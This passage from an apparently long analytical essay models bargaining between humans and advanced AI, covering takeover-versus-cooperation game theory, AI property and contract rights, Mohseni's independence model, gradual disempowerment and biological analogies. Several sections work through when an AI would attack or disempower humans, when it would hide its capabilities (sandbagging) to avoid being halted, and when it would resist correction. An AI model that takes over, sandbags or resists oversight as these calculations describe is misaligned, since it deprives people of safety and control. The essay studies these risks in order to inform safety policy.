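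Saklakov's figure of 48.75 holds only if a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt would end all the AI's reward, the most it would sacrifice to make the attempt is 99 times its chance of success, minus 50.25. At a 90 percent chance of success the AI would sacrifice up to about 39 steps, and at 60 percent only about 9. Below about 51 percent it wouldn't try even if the attempt required no sacrifice. Human-level AIs might often be in that position, but an ASI probably would not. An AI that expected its chances to improve might cooperate now and attack later, which would give humans the reason to strike first that Powell describes.

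The fixed chance of shutdown matters just as much. If humans reduced it from 1 percent to 0.1 percent per step, cooperation would be worth about 91 units, and the AI would take over only if the cost were below about 8 steps. If the cost is 20 steps, the AI attacks at the higher risk and cooperates at the lower one, so humans could prevent the attack by promising to shut it down less often. Saklakov proves that peace is unstable whenever the AI would not lose by taking over, because humans who know this will shut it down first. But his proof leaves out such deals, since humans in it can only trust the AI or attack it, and no agreement changes the risk of shutdown.

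If humans promised an AI fewer shutdowns, they would give up part of their protection against an AI whose goals they might have misjudged. The AI would also have to believe that a new government or a frightened public would not break the promise.

### Reasons to expect a settlement

Goldstein points out that most disputes between states don't end in war. An AI would often face the same potential losses that make peace attractive to states. An AI that depended on human-run power stations and chip factories would lose a great deal if a war destroyed them. Trade would also give both sides more to lose, and Goldstein suggests encouraging it by giving AIs property and contract rights. Humans and AIs might also avoid the largest sudden shifts in power, either by slowing development or because real military strength grows more slowly than test scores.

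AIs may also be able to make promises that people and states cannot. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AIs that commit to rules for how they will negotiate, called programs, and prove to each other what those rules are. One AI's rule can depend on the other's. For example, an AI might promise to accept an equal split if it can verify that the other will do the same, and otherwise to leave the resource alone. To make the promise checkable, it could use tools that let others inspect its workings, or hand its decisions to a successor that others have examined.

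This could solve the problem Powell describes, in which a growing power later breaks its promise. In the earlier example, an AI's chance of winning jumps from 30 to 80 percent. If the AI could bind itself and all its successors to leave humans 60 units a year, and humans could verify this, humans would have no reason to attack. It would have to make the promise before it became strong enough to ignore humans, and the promise would have to survive every later change to its design.

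The ability to make firm commitments can also cause wars. In one model that Baliga and Sjöström describe, each side tries to commit itself to a demand that the other would just barely accept. If trying takes very few resources, both sides try, and there is war whenever both succeed, because neither can then back down. War therefore becomes more likely as the attempts become more reliable. The chance of war is 25 percent if each attempt works half the time, and 81 percent if each works 90 percent of the time.

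Conditional promises can avoid some of these clashes, but not all. DiGiovanni describes an AI that demands everything if it can prove the other would give in, and otherwise insists on at least half and fights if they disagree. Two AIs that each insist on 60 percent will still clash, even if they understand each other's rules perfectly. An AI may also refuse to look at the other's commitments for a while, so that the other gains nothing by committing early to a high demand. If both do this, they may discover too late that their demands are incompatible. DiGiovanni assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information, so his model leaves out the bluffing that worried Fearon.

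These methods would probably work better between AIs than between AIs and humans. An AI could let people inspect its program, but they might not understand it, and an ASI might be able to design a program that only looked trustworthy. Humans have no program for an AI to inspect. AIs that could verify one another's promises might therefore settle their disputes peacefully and agree to take resources from humans, who could not join the deal on the same terms.

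## Whether contracts, property rights and law could keep the peace

People who can't read each other's minds still make deals with strangers, partly because a court can make whoever breaks the deal pay. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving capable AIs the right to make enforceable contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully harms them, as corporations already can. Peter Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher who applied Fearon's model of war to AI. Their proposal is meant to protect humans, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AIs can feel anything.

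### Why present law favours an attack

Today an AI is the property of a company, which owns whatever the AI earns, can cancel any deal it makes and may delete it at any time. A company would rather run an AI whose goals overlap with its own by 80 percent than one whose goals overlap by 40 percent, so it has good reason to delete or retrain the one with less overlap. That AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. If it resists, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company.

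Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. Humans could attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, for example. If humans don't attack, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If humans do attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by not attacking. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real payoffs might have a different order, and they chose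 this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threats of punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right not to be harmed is too little

An obvious remedy is to forbid companies to delete or reprogram an AI against its will. They could still make it work for them nearly all the time. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs for such a law:

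| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI obeys | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

If humans exploit the AI, it now does better by obeying than by attacking. If the AI obeys, humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. The result is peace, but only as long as the exploitation continues, because if humans left the AI alone, it would gain by attacking them.

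This peace is also fragile. It requires the AI to get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to share. In the table they have 5,000. If attacking a passive opponent were worth only 3,999, they would have too little to share, and no version of the right could keep the peace.

Humans would also be tempted to revoke the right, because everything it gives the AI comes at their expense. The AI would know this and might attack before they revoked it.

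### How small trades could outweigh an attack

Humans and an AI could sign a contract not to attack each other, but after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce smaller deals, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep such a deal and 1 if neither does. Without a court, a side that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with nothing, so neither can trust the other and they don't trade. If a court makes the cheater pay compensation and legal costs, the cheater gets only 2, and both sides keep the deal.

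Each trade earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 from an attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and can fight this war only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides do better by trading.

Their calculation leaves out impatience, which they say would generally just mean that more trades are needed. But no number of trades is enough for an agent that is too impatient. With a discount factor of δ per trade, trading for ever is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, that is a yearly discount factor of about 0.80, which seems achievable. If they trade once a year, the AI has to value next year almost exactly as much as this one. However, the model also understates the value of peace, because it leaves out the 3,000 that each side gets from living in peace. If we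 add that, trade has to bring in only another 2,000, and a yearly discount factor of about 0.58 is enough for daily traders.

The model also fixes the attacker's total at 5,000, however long the two sides have been trading. A real attacker could probably keep what it had already earned and take the other side's earnings too. The fixed total matters in the three-round example in the appendix to *AI Rights for Human Safety*, where each trade earns 4 and a successful attack gives a total of 10. Three trades earn 12, so trading is better than attacking. But if the attacker kept the 8 it had earned from two trades, attacking in the third round would leave it with 18. Each side would expect the other to attack then, so it would attack in the second round instead, and by the same reasoning in the first.

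Salib and Goldstein accept that trade keeps the peace only if it has no known end. In episode 44 of a podcast on AI risk, Filan (2025) asked Salib whether humans would attack early if they expected AIs to become strong enough to take everything. Salib agreed that if both sides could foresee trade becoming worthless in the near future, they would probably fight now, though an end two million years away might make no difference. He thought people should be "medium worried" about this.

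Even endless trade doesn't guarantee peace. Once trading is worth more than 5,000, the value of a successful attack, each side does best to trade if the other trades, but still does best to attack if the other attacks. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it is at least 50 percent sure that the other will. At 10,000 it needs to be only about 17 percent sure. At 5,001, which takes 1,667 trades, it needs to be 99.9 percent sure, so relying on the other side would still be very risky.

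Salib and Goldstein think law could help create this confidence. If humans gave AIs rights while humans could still force them to work, humans would be giving up something valuable, which would show that they meant to trade. As evidence that trade promotes peace, Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade can restrain people who could otherwise fight, but they are weaker evidence about an ASI, which might need human goods much less than these groups need each other's.

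### Barnett's case for freedom

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett supports Salib and Goldstein's proposal and stresses that it would reduce deception. He expects the first misaligned AIs that can make long-term plans to be too weak to take over. If humans can delete or modify them at will, they have reason to hide their goals and try to escape. Humans will then tighten their controls, and the AIs will look for better ways to evade them. An AI that can own property and pursue its goals openly has less reason to hide them. For example, an AI of roughly human ability that wants paperclips would probably get more by buying them than by stealing them and risking deactivation.

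Barnett would also keep some controls. He thinks the rights would do little harm if AIs were aligned, since aligned AIs could give their income to humans.

A commenter compared this to preventing burglary by giving burglars money. Wherever the legal limits are set, some AI will gain by breaking them. An AI that can own property can make more paperclips than one that can't, but one that can also start pandemics might make even more. Barnett replied that people with different aims usually live together peacefully. He cited Fearon's argument that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, not simply because they want different things. The commenter answered that a bargain with an AI that could start a pandemic might be extortion, and that the AI could demand more five minutes later. People also obey laws partly because they want to fit in, and an AI might not want to.

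The commenter imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease, with a 40 percent chance of being caught. Suppose it owns 100 units and would lose everything if caught. Releasing the disease would leave it with an expected 120 units, so it would go ahead. It would obey the law if the chance of detection were above 50 percent. An AI that owned nothing and expected to be deleted anyway would have no reason to obey, however likely detection was. The example supports Barnett's view that rights can make AIs safer, but only if humans can also detect serious crimes.

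Barnett also makes a moral argument. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he compares AIs to children, whom we allow to grow up, become free and perhaps become powerful. He thinks an AI with a similar kind of mind should have the same freedom. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025), he adds that protecting such an AI from harm would not be enough if it couldn't pursue its own interests. If he is right, AIs might deserve rights even if those rights made humans less safe.

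### Rights that make AIs richer

An AI that can own property can spend it on weapons, political influence or more computing power. In Filan's example, someone sends an AI some chips in return for treating a mole, and the AI uses the chips to get better at war before it treats the mole.

Salib and Goldstein reply that rights would make little difference to most AIs. Humans can control weak AIs anyway. The most powerful AIs might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking, and if those came first, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." Rights matter for AIs in between, which might win or lose a war. Some superintelligent AIs could belong to this group, if human work were still worth buying or humans could still do them serious damage. The argument would not apply to a superintelligent AI that met neither condition.

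Without rights, an AI in the middle group would attack anyway, so at worst rights would delay the war. But delay could be disastrous if the AI grows stronger in the meantime. If humans would have no chance of winning by then, giving the AI rights improves their chances only if peace is more likely to last than humans are to win today. For example, if humans have an 80 percent chance of winning today, peace has to be more than 80 percent likely to last.

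Trade makes it safer to let an AI grow. In Powell's model, if war destroys a fifth of everything, a sudden rise of more than 25 percentage points in one side's chance of winning leads to war. If war also ended trade worth another fifth, the rise would have to exceed about 67 points. A large enough jump in power would still cause a war, contrary to Salib and Goldstein's suggestion that mutually beneficial rights avoid this problem altogether.

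The proposal would also attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. Fines would depend on how much a violation helped the AI to gain power, even if the violation had harmed nobody yet. Suppose secretly improving itself is worth 1,000 units to an AI and inspectors catch one violation in five. The fine must then be more than 5,000 units to deter the AI. If the AI owns only 3,000, it can't pay that much, so the fine won't deter it. Fines can deter a richer AI more easily because it has more to lose, but it can also afford more weapons.

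Humans could keep some leverage if they were able to destroy things an AI needs. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. Losing that production would hurt AIs more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary chips. The system would also give an AI a reason to disable it first.

In the podcast, Salib suggested making rights conditional on rules that slow AI progress. An AI unsure of winning a war might accept a slower but safer future, but one sure of winning would have little reason to.

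### More than two players

Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as a single player, but a company that deletes an AI gets most of the benefit while others bear most of the risk. Suppose a company gains $1 billion by deleting and replacing an AI, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI fights back and does $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth. If it is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so it deletes the AI.

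An AI also finds it harder to trust that nobody will attack when there are many human players. Suppose it will trade if it is at least 50 percent sure of being safe, and each company or government that could attack it decides independently and is 90 percent likely to hold back. If there are five of them, the chance that all hold back is 59 percent, so the AI trades. If there are ten, the chance is 35 percent, so the AI attacks. A law that restrained all ten could prevent this.

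Having several AIs could help or hurt humans. Suppose an AI earns 3 units a day by trading with humans and 30 by trading with other AIs. If the other AIs don't care what it does to humans, it loses only 3 units a day by attacking humans. If they refuse to trade with any AI that breaks the law, it loses 33. Human safety may then depend on whether AIs enforce the law on one another.

### Sharing the AIs' own law

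In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson hopes that people could live off their property, like retirees abroad, if AIs used the same law to keep the peace with humans as they used among themselves. AIs that relied on property law would hesitate to break it, because doing so could make their own property less safe.

Suppose ten AIs own 90 units each and humans own 100. If the AIs take everything humans own and split it equally, each gains 10 units. But if this creates a 10 percent chance that each AI will later lose everything to the others, the expected gain is zero. If humans own only 10 units, each AI gains just 1 unit, and a risk of about 1.1 percent is enough to cancel the gain. Humans might therefore be safer when they own a smaller share.

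The argument that AIs would respect human property to keep their own secure fails if they can write a law that excludes humans. For example, they might protect only owners whose programs other AIs can verify. Taking human property would then set no precedent for taking an AI's. Governments have treated weaker peoples in a similar way. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but nobody enforced the ruling effectively, and the US government went on to remove the Cherokee from their land.

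AIs might not have to exclude humans openly. A heavy tax on land not used as productively as possible would apply equally to everyone but ruin most human farmers. Salib and Goldstein note that countries rarely tax non-citizens and foreign companies so heavily that their property rights become worthless, even though these groups have few or no political rights. Such a tax would end valuable trade, which gives countries a reason not to impose it. Humans who lived only on their property would not have this protection, because they would have no work to withhold.

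In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson suggests that older generations could pay younger ones to stay loyal in particular ways. He thinks enforcing such contracts would be easier and safer than proving that every future AI will have good values. A reader objected that property is itself a social convention, and that the contracts would be worthless if later AIs abandoned it.

AIs may also have less use for law than humans do. According to the University of Oxford's announcement of a lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), rules are valuable to people because people have limited memories, are prone to bias and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Advanced AIs don't share all these limitations. AIs with different goals would still have disputes, but they might settle them with verified programs instead of courts, which would leave humans out.

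### Who would enforce the law

A court can order a bank to hand over an AI's money, but if the AI's wealth consists of computers that it controls and defends, someone has to take them by force. An AI too strong for the police will obey only if obeying is worth more to it than refusing. Suppose a court orders it to pay 50 units, and people will stop trading with it if it refuses. It will pay if future trade is worth 400 units to it, but not if that trade is worth 30.

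Filan asked whether reputation could replace courts. Salib thought that it could in small communities, where the same people deal with one another repeatedly, but that a complex economy of strangers also needs courts. Reputation would also be of little use to an AI whose owner could lawfully empty its accounts.

Salib's own example of a strong party that holds back is the United States, which could seize Guatemala's natural resources but finds it cheaper to buy the country's coffee. No court prevents the seizure. On his account, it doesn't happen because conquest is expensive and trade is useful, but neither has to be true for an ASI.

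Humans could instead ask a stronger AI to enforce the law, but that AI could take whatever it was supposed to protect. They would have to trust its goals, which Hanson hoped to avoid. This might still be easier than making every AI trustworthy, since only the enforcer would need the right goals.

Several AIs could also share the job of enforcing the law. A commenter on Hanson's post argued that markets have been fair only when someone prevented the powerful from cheating, and that many competing AIs might do this where a single ruler would not. Suppose three equally strong AIs enforce the law, so that any two can stop the third. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of betraying humans, the chance that at least two do so is 2.8 percent. If all three are copies of the same system and make the same choice, the chance is 10 percent.

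## Whether peace lasts once AI no longer needs humans

Trade, taxation and law restrain a strong AI only while it gains something from productive humans or would lose something by attacking them. An AI that could run its own mines, power stations and chip factories would gain little from people, and the damage they could do would matter less as it grew richer. Mohseni models this change and asks whether humans would still be at least as well off as they were before AI.

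### The model

Humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, and their payoff is:

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

Here s measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises s by giving people better crops, medicines and machines. If s is 10, humans can reach 0.63 with a tenth of the resources. In general, they need a share of 1/s to be as well off as before.

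The AI's capability, κ, is how much of its own goal it achieves per unit of resources. The AI achieves κ(1 − x) if humans receive enough to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they receive less, it achieves only a fraction θ of that, where θ is the AI's independence. An AI with a θ of 0.4 could produce 40 percent of its full output without humans. The AI's total payoff is (1 − α) times its goal output plus α times the human payoff, where α is its alignment.

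If bargaining fails, with or without a war, humans lose a fraction δ of the payoff they had before AI, and the AI loses a fraction γ of its greatest possible output. If humans had 0.63 before AI and δ is 0.4, failure would leave them with 0.38 (their disagreement point), so they would accept a deal that gives them 0.40. The last parameter, p, is the AI's bargaining power, which represents advantages such as patience and speed. When p is close to 1, the AI gets almost the best deal humans will accept.

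### What an indifferent AI would pay for

Suppose that α and γ are both zero, so the AI doesn't care about humans and loses nothing if bargaining fails. If it leaves humans a share x and they cooperate, it gets κ(1 − x). If it takes everything and works alone, it gets κθ. It therefore gains from cooperation only if:

κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ

Humans need a share above 1/s to be better off than before, so a deal that benefits both sides exists only if θ is below 1 − 1/s. When s is 10, the limit is 0.9, assuming a tenth of the resources is also enough to sustain human labour. If sustaining it takes a fifth, the limit falls to 0.8.

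The AI's capability cancels out of the condition, because an AI that becomes a thousand times more capable produces a thousand times as much both with and without human help. Independence, rather than capability, ends the exchange. At a θ of 0.95, the AI would give humans at most a twentieth of the resources, leaving them with about 62 percent of their old payoff.

This is also Mohseni's answer to Smith. Comparative advantage means that human work adds something to the AI's output, so θ is below 1. But if people need a tenth of all resources, their work has to add more than a tenth of the AI's full output. Competition among AIs for human partners doesn't remove this limit. If θ is 0.8, rival bidders could push the human share up to 0.2, twice what people need, but if θ is 0.97, they would offer at most 0.03, however many of them there were.

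Even when a good deal is possible, humans may not get it. Suppose an AI depends on humans completely, but they can keep working on a twentieth of the resources and would be worse off still if talks failed. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would pay them that twentieth and no more. In Mohseni's main illustration, s is 3, so a good deal is possible until θ reaches 0.67. But the AI's bargaining power rises along with its independence, and humans fall below their old payoff when θ is only about 0.34. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A good deal was possible in 62 percent of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37 percent. (These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.)

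Humans have a second source of leverage if they can damage things the AI wants. An AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them better off than before only if 1 − θ + γ is greater than 1/s. Once the AI is fully independent, γ alone has to exceed 1/s. Suppose humans could destroy 20 units of output. If the AI could produce 100 units, γ is 0.2, which is more than the tenth they need. If it could produce 1,000, γ is only 0.02, and the same threat no longer protects them. Mohseni wouldn't call such a peace mutualism even while it lasted, because the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist.

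### How much the AI would have to care

A fully independent AI with nothing to fear from humans will leave them as well off as before only if it cares about them. When the AI also has all the bargaining power, we can find the alignment this requires by asking what it would do with one more small piece of resources. Keeping the piece is worth (1 − α)κ to it. Giving it to humans who already have the share 1/s is worth α × s/e, where e is about 2.72. The AI gives them more than 1/s only if the second amount is larger, which means:

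α > κ / (κ + s/e)

| AI capability (κ) | Alignment needed if s stays at 10 | Alignment needed if s rises as fast as κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

In the middle column, the AI can do more and more with each piece of land, while humans still need a tenth of the resources. In the last column, AI also keeps improving human technology, and by the last row people need only a thousandth. The required alignment then levels off. Weaker bargaining power would help only a little. With s at 10, the AI needs an alignment of at least 0.61 at a capability of 10, and at least 0.99 at 1,000, however the two sides bargain.

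An AI at the threshold alignment of 0.996 would still spend nine-tenths of all resources on its own goal. The threshold is so high because all resources together are worth 1,000 to the AI on its own scale, while the human payoff can never exceed 1. Mohseni warns that a value of α is meaningful only relative to the units chosen. The claim that the required value approaches 1 holds for any fixed units, but it depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes worth ever more to it relative to what the unit is worth to humans.

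Peace requires much less alignment if the value of the AI's goal doesn't grow with its capability. Mohseni looked separately at cases in which independence, bargaining power and human losses from conflict were all high. The median alignment needed was 0.98 if the value grew with capability and 0.51 if it didn't.

Caring about the wrong thing reduces an AI's effective alignment. Suppose an AI has an α of 0.8, but half of what it cares about is a score that stays the same whatever people receive. It bargains exactly like an AI with an α of 0.67. At a capability of 10 and an s of 10, an α of 0.67 is too low for peace to last, although 0.8 would have been enough.

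If people also want to be able to correct the AI, they need it to be somewhat aligned even if its goal is satiable. Barnett argues that satisfying humans takes few resources, so an AI with a satiable goal has little reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that this holds if humans care only about consumption. But suppose they put half their weight on control, and the AI expects to reach its goal fully unless they correct it. If they would correct it half the time, its α (how much it cares about people) must be at least 0.5 for it to accept their control. If they would correct it 90 percent of the time, α must be at least 0.64. The threshold rises because better oversight gives the AI more reason to resist.

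### Promises and hidden abilities

Humans might stop developing AI before it becomes independent, even when both sides could gain from continuing. Suppose humans now get 60 units a year and the AI gets 40. A more capable AI would raise the total to 300, but humans expect to get only 50 once it no longer needs them, so they halt development. Both sides would be better off if development continued and humans got 80 units and the AI 220, but humans can't rely on the AI to keep to that split. This is Powell's commitment problem, except that humans halt development instead of attacking. As before, a binding promise would solve the problem only if the AI made it while humans could still halt development.

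Partial alignment can make the problem worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, if the AI doesn't care about humans at all, humans halt development in 65 percent of possible later situations, at a loss to both sides. If α, the AI's degree of concern for humans, is 0.8, they do so in 86 percent. A weak AI with that much concern leaves humans all the resources, but a far more capable one would leave them much less, so humans have a great deal to lose by continuing development. The harmful halts disappear once α passes about 0.995.

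Humans also need to know when to stop an AI. Suppose they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, and being allowed to continue is worth 100 units to the AI. Hiding its ability reduces its payoff by 10 units, and tests detect the deception 60 percent of the time. The AI then gets 30 units on average by hiding and nothing by being honest, so it hides. It would be honest only if tests detected the deception more than 90 percent of the time.

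Mohseni proves that well-aligned and misaligned AIs would both hide their abilities under these conditions, as long as capable AIs are rare enough that people don't halt development after every low score. So hiding would not be evidence of bad goals, and a low score would not be good evidence of low ability. Researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on such tests. Mohseni recommends not basing decisions to halt development on capability alone.

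The aligned AI in this result cares about human welfare but has no separate commitment to honesty. It hides partly because it expects people to benefit if development continues. Developers might avoid the problem by training an AI to tell the truth about itself even when it disagrees with how people would likely respond, but they would still have to know that the training had worked.

### Which humans keep their leverage

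An AI may depend heavily on human work without giving much in return. Suppose it would give as many as 50 units to have its power lines maintained, and either of two towns could do the work. Each town had 20 units before AI and would have 5 if it got no deal. If one town asks for 40, the other can ask for 39, and the bidding continues until the winner gets about 5. If the towns bargained together, they could ask for nearly 50, as could one town if only it had the skills.

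So the people with leverage are those who control a bottleneck, something the AI needs and can't get elsewhere. In Mohseni's example, 5 percent of humans control a bottleneck, perhaps computing and its supply chain. Even if the AI isn't aligned at all, this group stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92. For everyone else to stay better off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 even when θ is only 0.5. The gap comes from Mohseni's assumptions that the rest of the population bargains from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict. Both seem plausible if an AI could easily replace any of these people with another.

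Proposals to control AI through chips and data centres could thus preserve leverage for a few companies or governments and do little for anyone else. Whether most people did well would then depend on how much those few cared about them, which is the alignment problem with people in place of the AI.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen without any AI seeking power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of US spending, and for over a century about 60 percent of US national income has gone to workers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Voting matters too, but Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence may matter more and that people overlook it because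 they have never lived without it.

If AI did all this work, elections could matter less without anyone abolishing them. A company that profits from automation could use its wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and then use the new laws to automate more. Remedies that restore people's economic influence may also weaken their political influence. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but they then depend on payments from a government that no longer relies on their taxes.

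Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs while the economy grows quickly. Kulveit and colleagues consider even relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to goals it chose.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while institutions decay. That combination may be unstable, because failing institutions could slow AI down while it still depends on human-run power grids and chip factories. The delay could give people time to respond, but it might do them little good because they depend on the same power grids.

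### What oil states suggest

Some governments already depend little on their people's work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares states in a future with advanced AI to those that live mainly on oil or mineral sales today. Such a government gains little revenue by educating its citizens, and many of these countries have poor populations despite their wealth. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because an oil state still needs people to pump the oil and guard the palace. They accept that parents may always want human teachers, but governments have less reason to fund the schools that employ those teachers if education no longer brings in revenue.

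They cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

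The difference shows that a ruler's independence from taxpayers doesn't determine how people live. Eibl and Hertog argue that such rulers spend on welfare when they think it will help them stay in power. In Mohseni's terms, people under these rulers have little leverage through their work but may have some through the trouble they could cause. An AI-run police force could remove that leverage too, by predicting protests and stopping them early.

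Drago and Laine use Norway as their best case. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and its people are well off. It was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't depend on citizens' work. But its government still needs citizens for the rest of its revenue, and as soldiers and officials. Every oil state has needed its citizens for something, so none of them shows what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens at all.

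### Partners that became unnecessary

Some mutualisms, relationships that benefit both species, have lasted between very unequal partners. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that usually supply its energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. As they became part of the cell, these bacteria lost 1,000 to 3,000 genes or passed them to the host's nucleus, according to Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*. The cell now makes more than 95 percent of mitochondrial proteins outside the mitochondrion and sends them in, as *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import* explains. The partnership has lasted well over a billion years, but the host controls most of what its partner needs.

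One group of cells has lost its mitochondria. One member, *Monocercomonoides*, lives in animals' intestines, where there is little oxygen and it can make energy in other ways. Its ancestors needed mitochondria to assemble clusters of iron and sulphur, which all cells need, until they acquired genes from other microbes that let them do this elsewhere in the cell. When Karnkowska, Hampl and others sequenced its genome, they found no trace of a mitochondrion. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the loss in two related species and dated it to about 100 million years ago.

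The replacement genes probably came before the mitochondrion was lost. *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata* infers this from a close relative that has the genes but still keeps a reduced mitochondrion. That fits Mohseni's argument that a partnership becomes vulnerable once the stronger side can do without it. The relative also shows that replacing one function isn't always enough for the mitochondrion to be lost, because its reduced mitochondrion still has other functions. The parasite *Entamoeba histolytica* has kept a remnant of its mitochondrion that supplies neither energy nor iron–sulphur clusters, probably because the remnant makes a compound needed for another stage of life. Karnkowska and Hampl knew of no other organism that had lost its mitochondria completely.

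Plants have ended partnerships more often. Most of them trade sugars for nutrients with fungi in their roots. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* identifies about 25 separate cases in which seed plants gave up this trade completely. The loss was stable only if the plant had other partners in its roots or another way to get nutrients, such as the insects that feed carnivorous plants. But Montero, Freund and Fukushima (2025), in *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants*, found that some lineages lost the fungi before they became carnivorous, and that one carnivorous plant, *Roridula gorgonias*, still has them.

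Whether a partnership lasts can also depend on the weaker partner's independence. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* suggests that partnerships may have broken down more easily when the fungi could still get their own carbon. Humans who could live without the AI's goods would likewise find it easier to end the partnership, if the AI let them keep their land.

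These cases support the claim that dependence holds unequal partners together, but we can infer little from them about how fast a partnership would end. A cell can replace its mitochondria only if useful genes happen to arrive, whereas an ASI could design substitutes for human workers. Mitochondria have also survived because they nearly always performed some function that nothing else in the cell did, but an ASI could by definition perform all of ours.

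Domesticated animals suggest another way for a weaker partner to survive. Chickens far outnumber humans, so farming has made them extremely successful by biologists' measure, which is survival and reproduction. But Mohseni judges by how well the weaker side lives, and many farmed chickens have lived badly. Humans kept by an AI might be numerous and well fed, but the AI would decide how they lived and how many there were, as farmers did with horses, most of which disappeared once they were no longer needed.

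### What is proved and what is assumed

Mohseni proves that exchange can't keep humans as well off as before once θ passes the limit. The claim that AI will pass it is an assumption, though a reasonable one for an ASI in the long run, because a system that can do every task better than humans doesn't need their skills. But it also needs machines to do the work. Without enough robots, an ASI could be better than any human at mining and electrical work and still have to hire people. Humans would have their best chance to secure lasting terms while it still depended on them. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much of the labour, chips and power that AI needs still depends on people.

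The argument also assumes that an AI's demand for resources grows faster than human needs shrink. If human technology keeps pace with the AI's capability, the required alignment stays at 0.73 (last column of the earlier table). Human technology probably couldn't keep pace for ever, since a human body needs roughly 100 watts however good the technology is. The problem would be much easier if the AI's goal could be fully satisfied. If the AI could get everything it wanted without using anything humans had, δ would be zero. People would no longer have a partner, but they would be no worse off than before AI.

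Mohseni also sets γ at zero for most results, which means the AI would get all the resources if talks failed. If humans could instead hold on to a third of them, a fully independent AI could reach only two-thirds of its greatest output without a deal, so γ would be a third. If better technology raised s to 10, humans would need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as before. They could trade some of their land to the AI for that technology, keep a fifth of all resources and end up better off, even though the AI needed none of their labour. So secure property can give humans leverage even when their work is no longer useful, but they must be able to defend it or have someone else enforce their rights.

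A superintelligent AI that could easily take everything would leave humans nothing, unless an enforcer that cared about humans stopped it. Even an AI that cared about humans might lose ground to others that gave them nothing.

### Why Thompson is more optimistic

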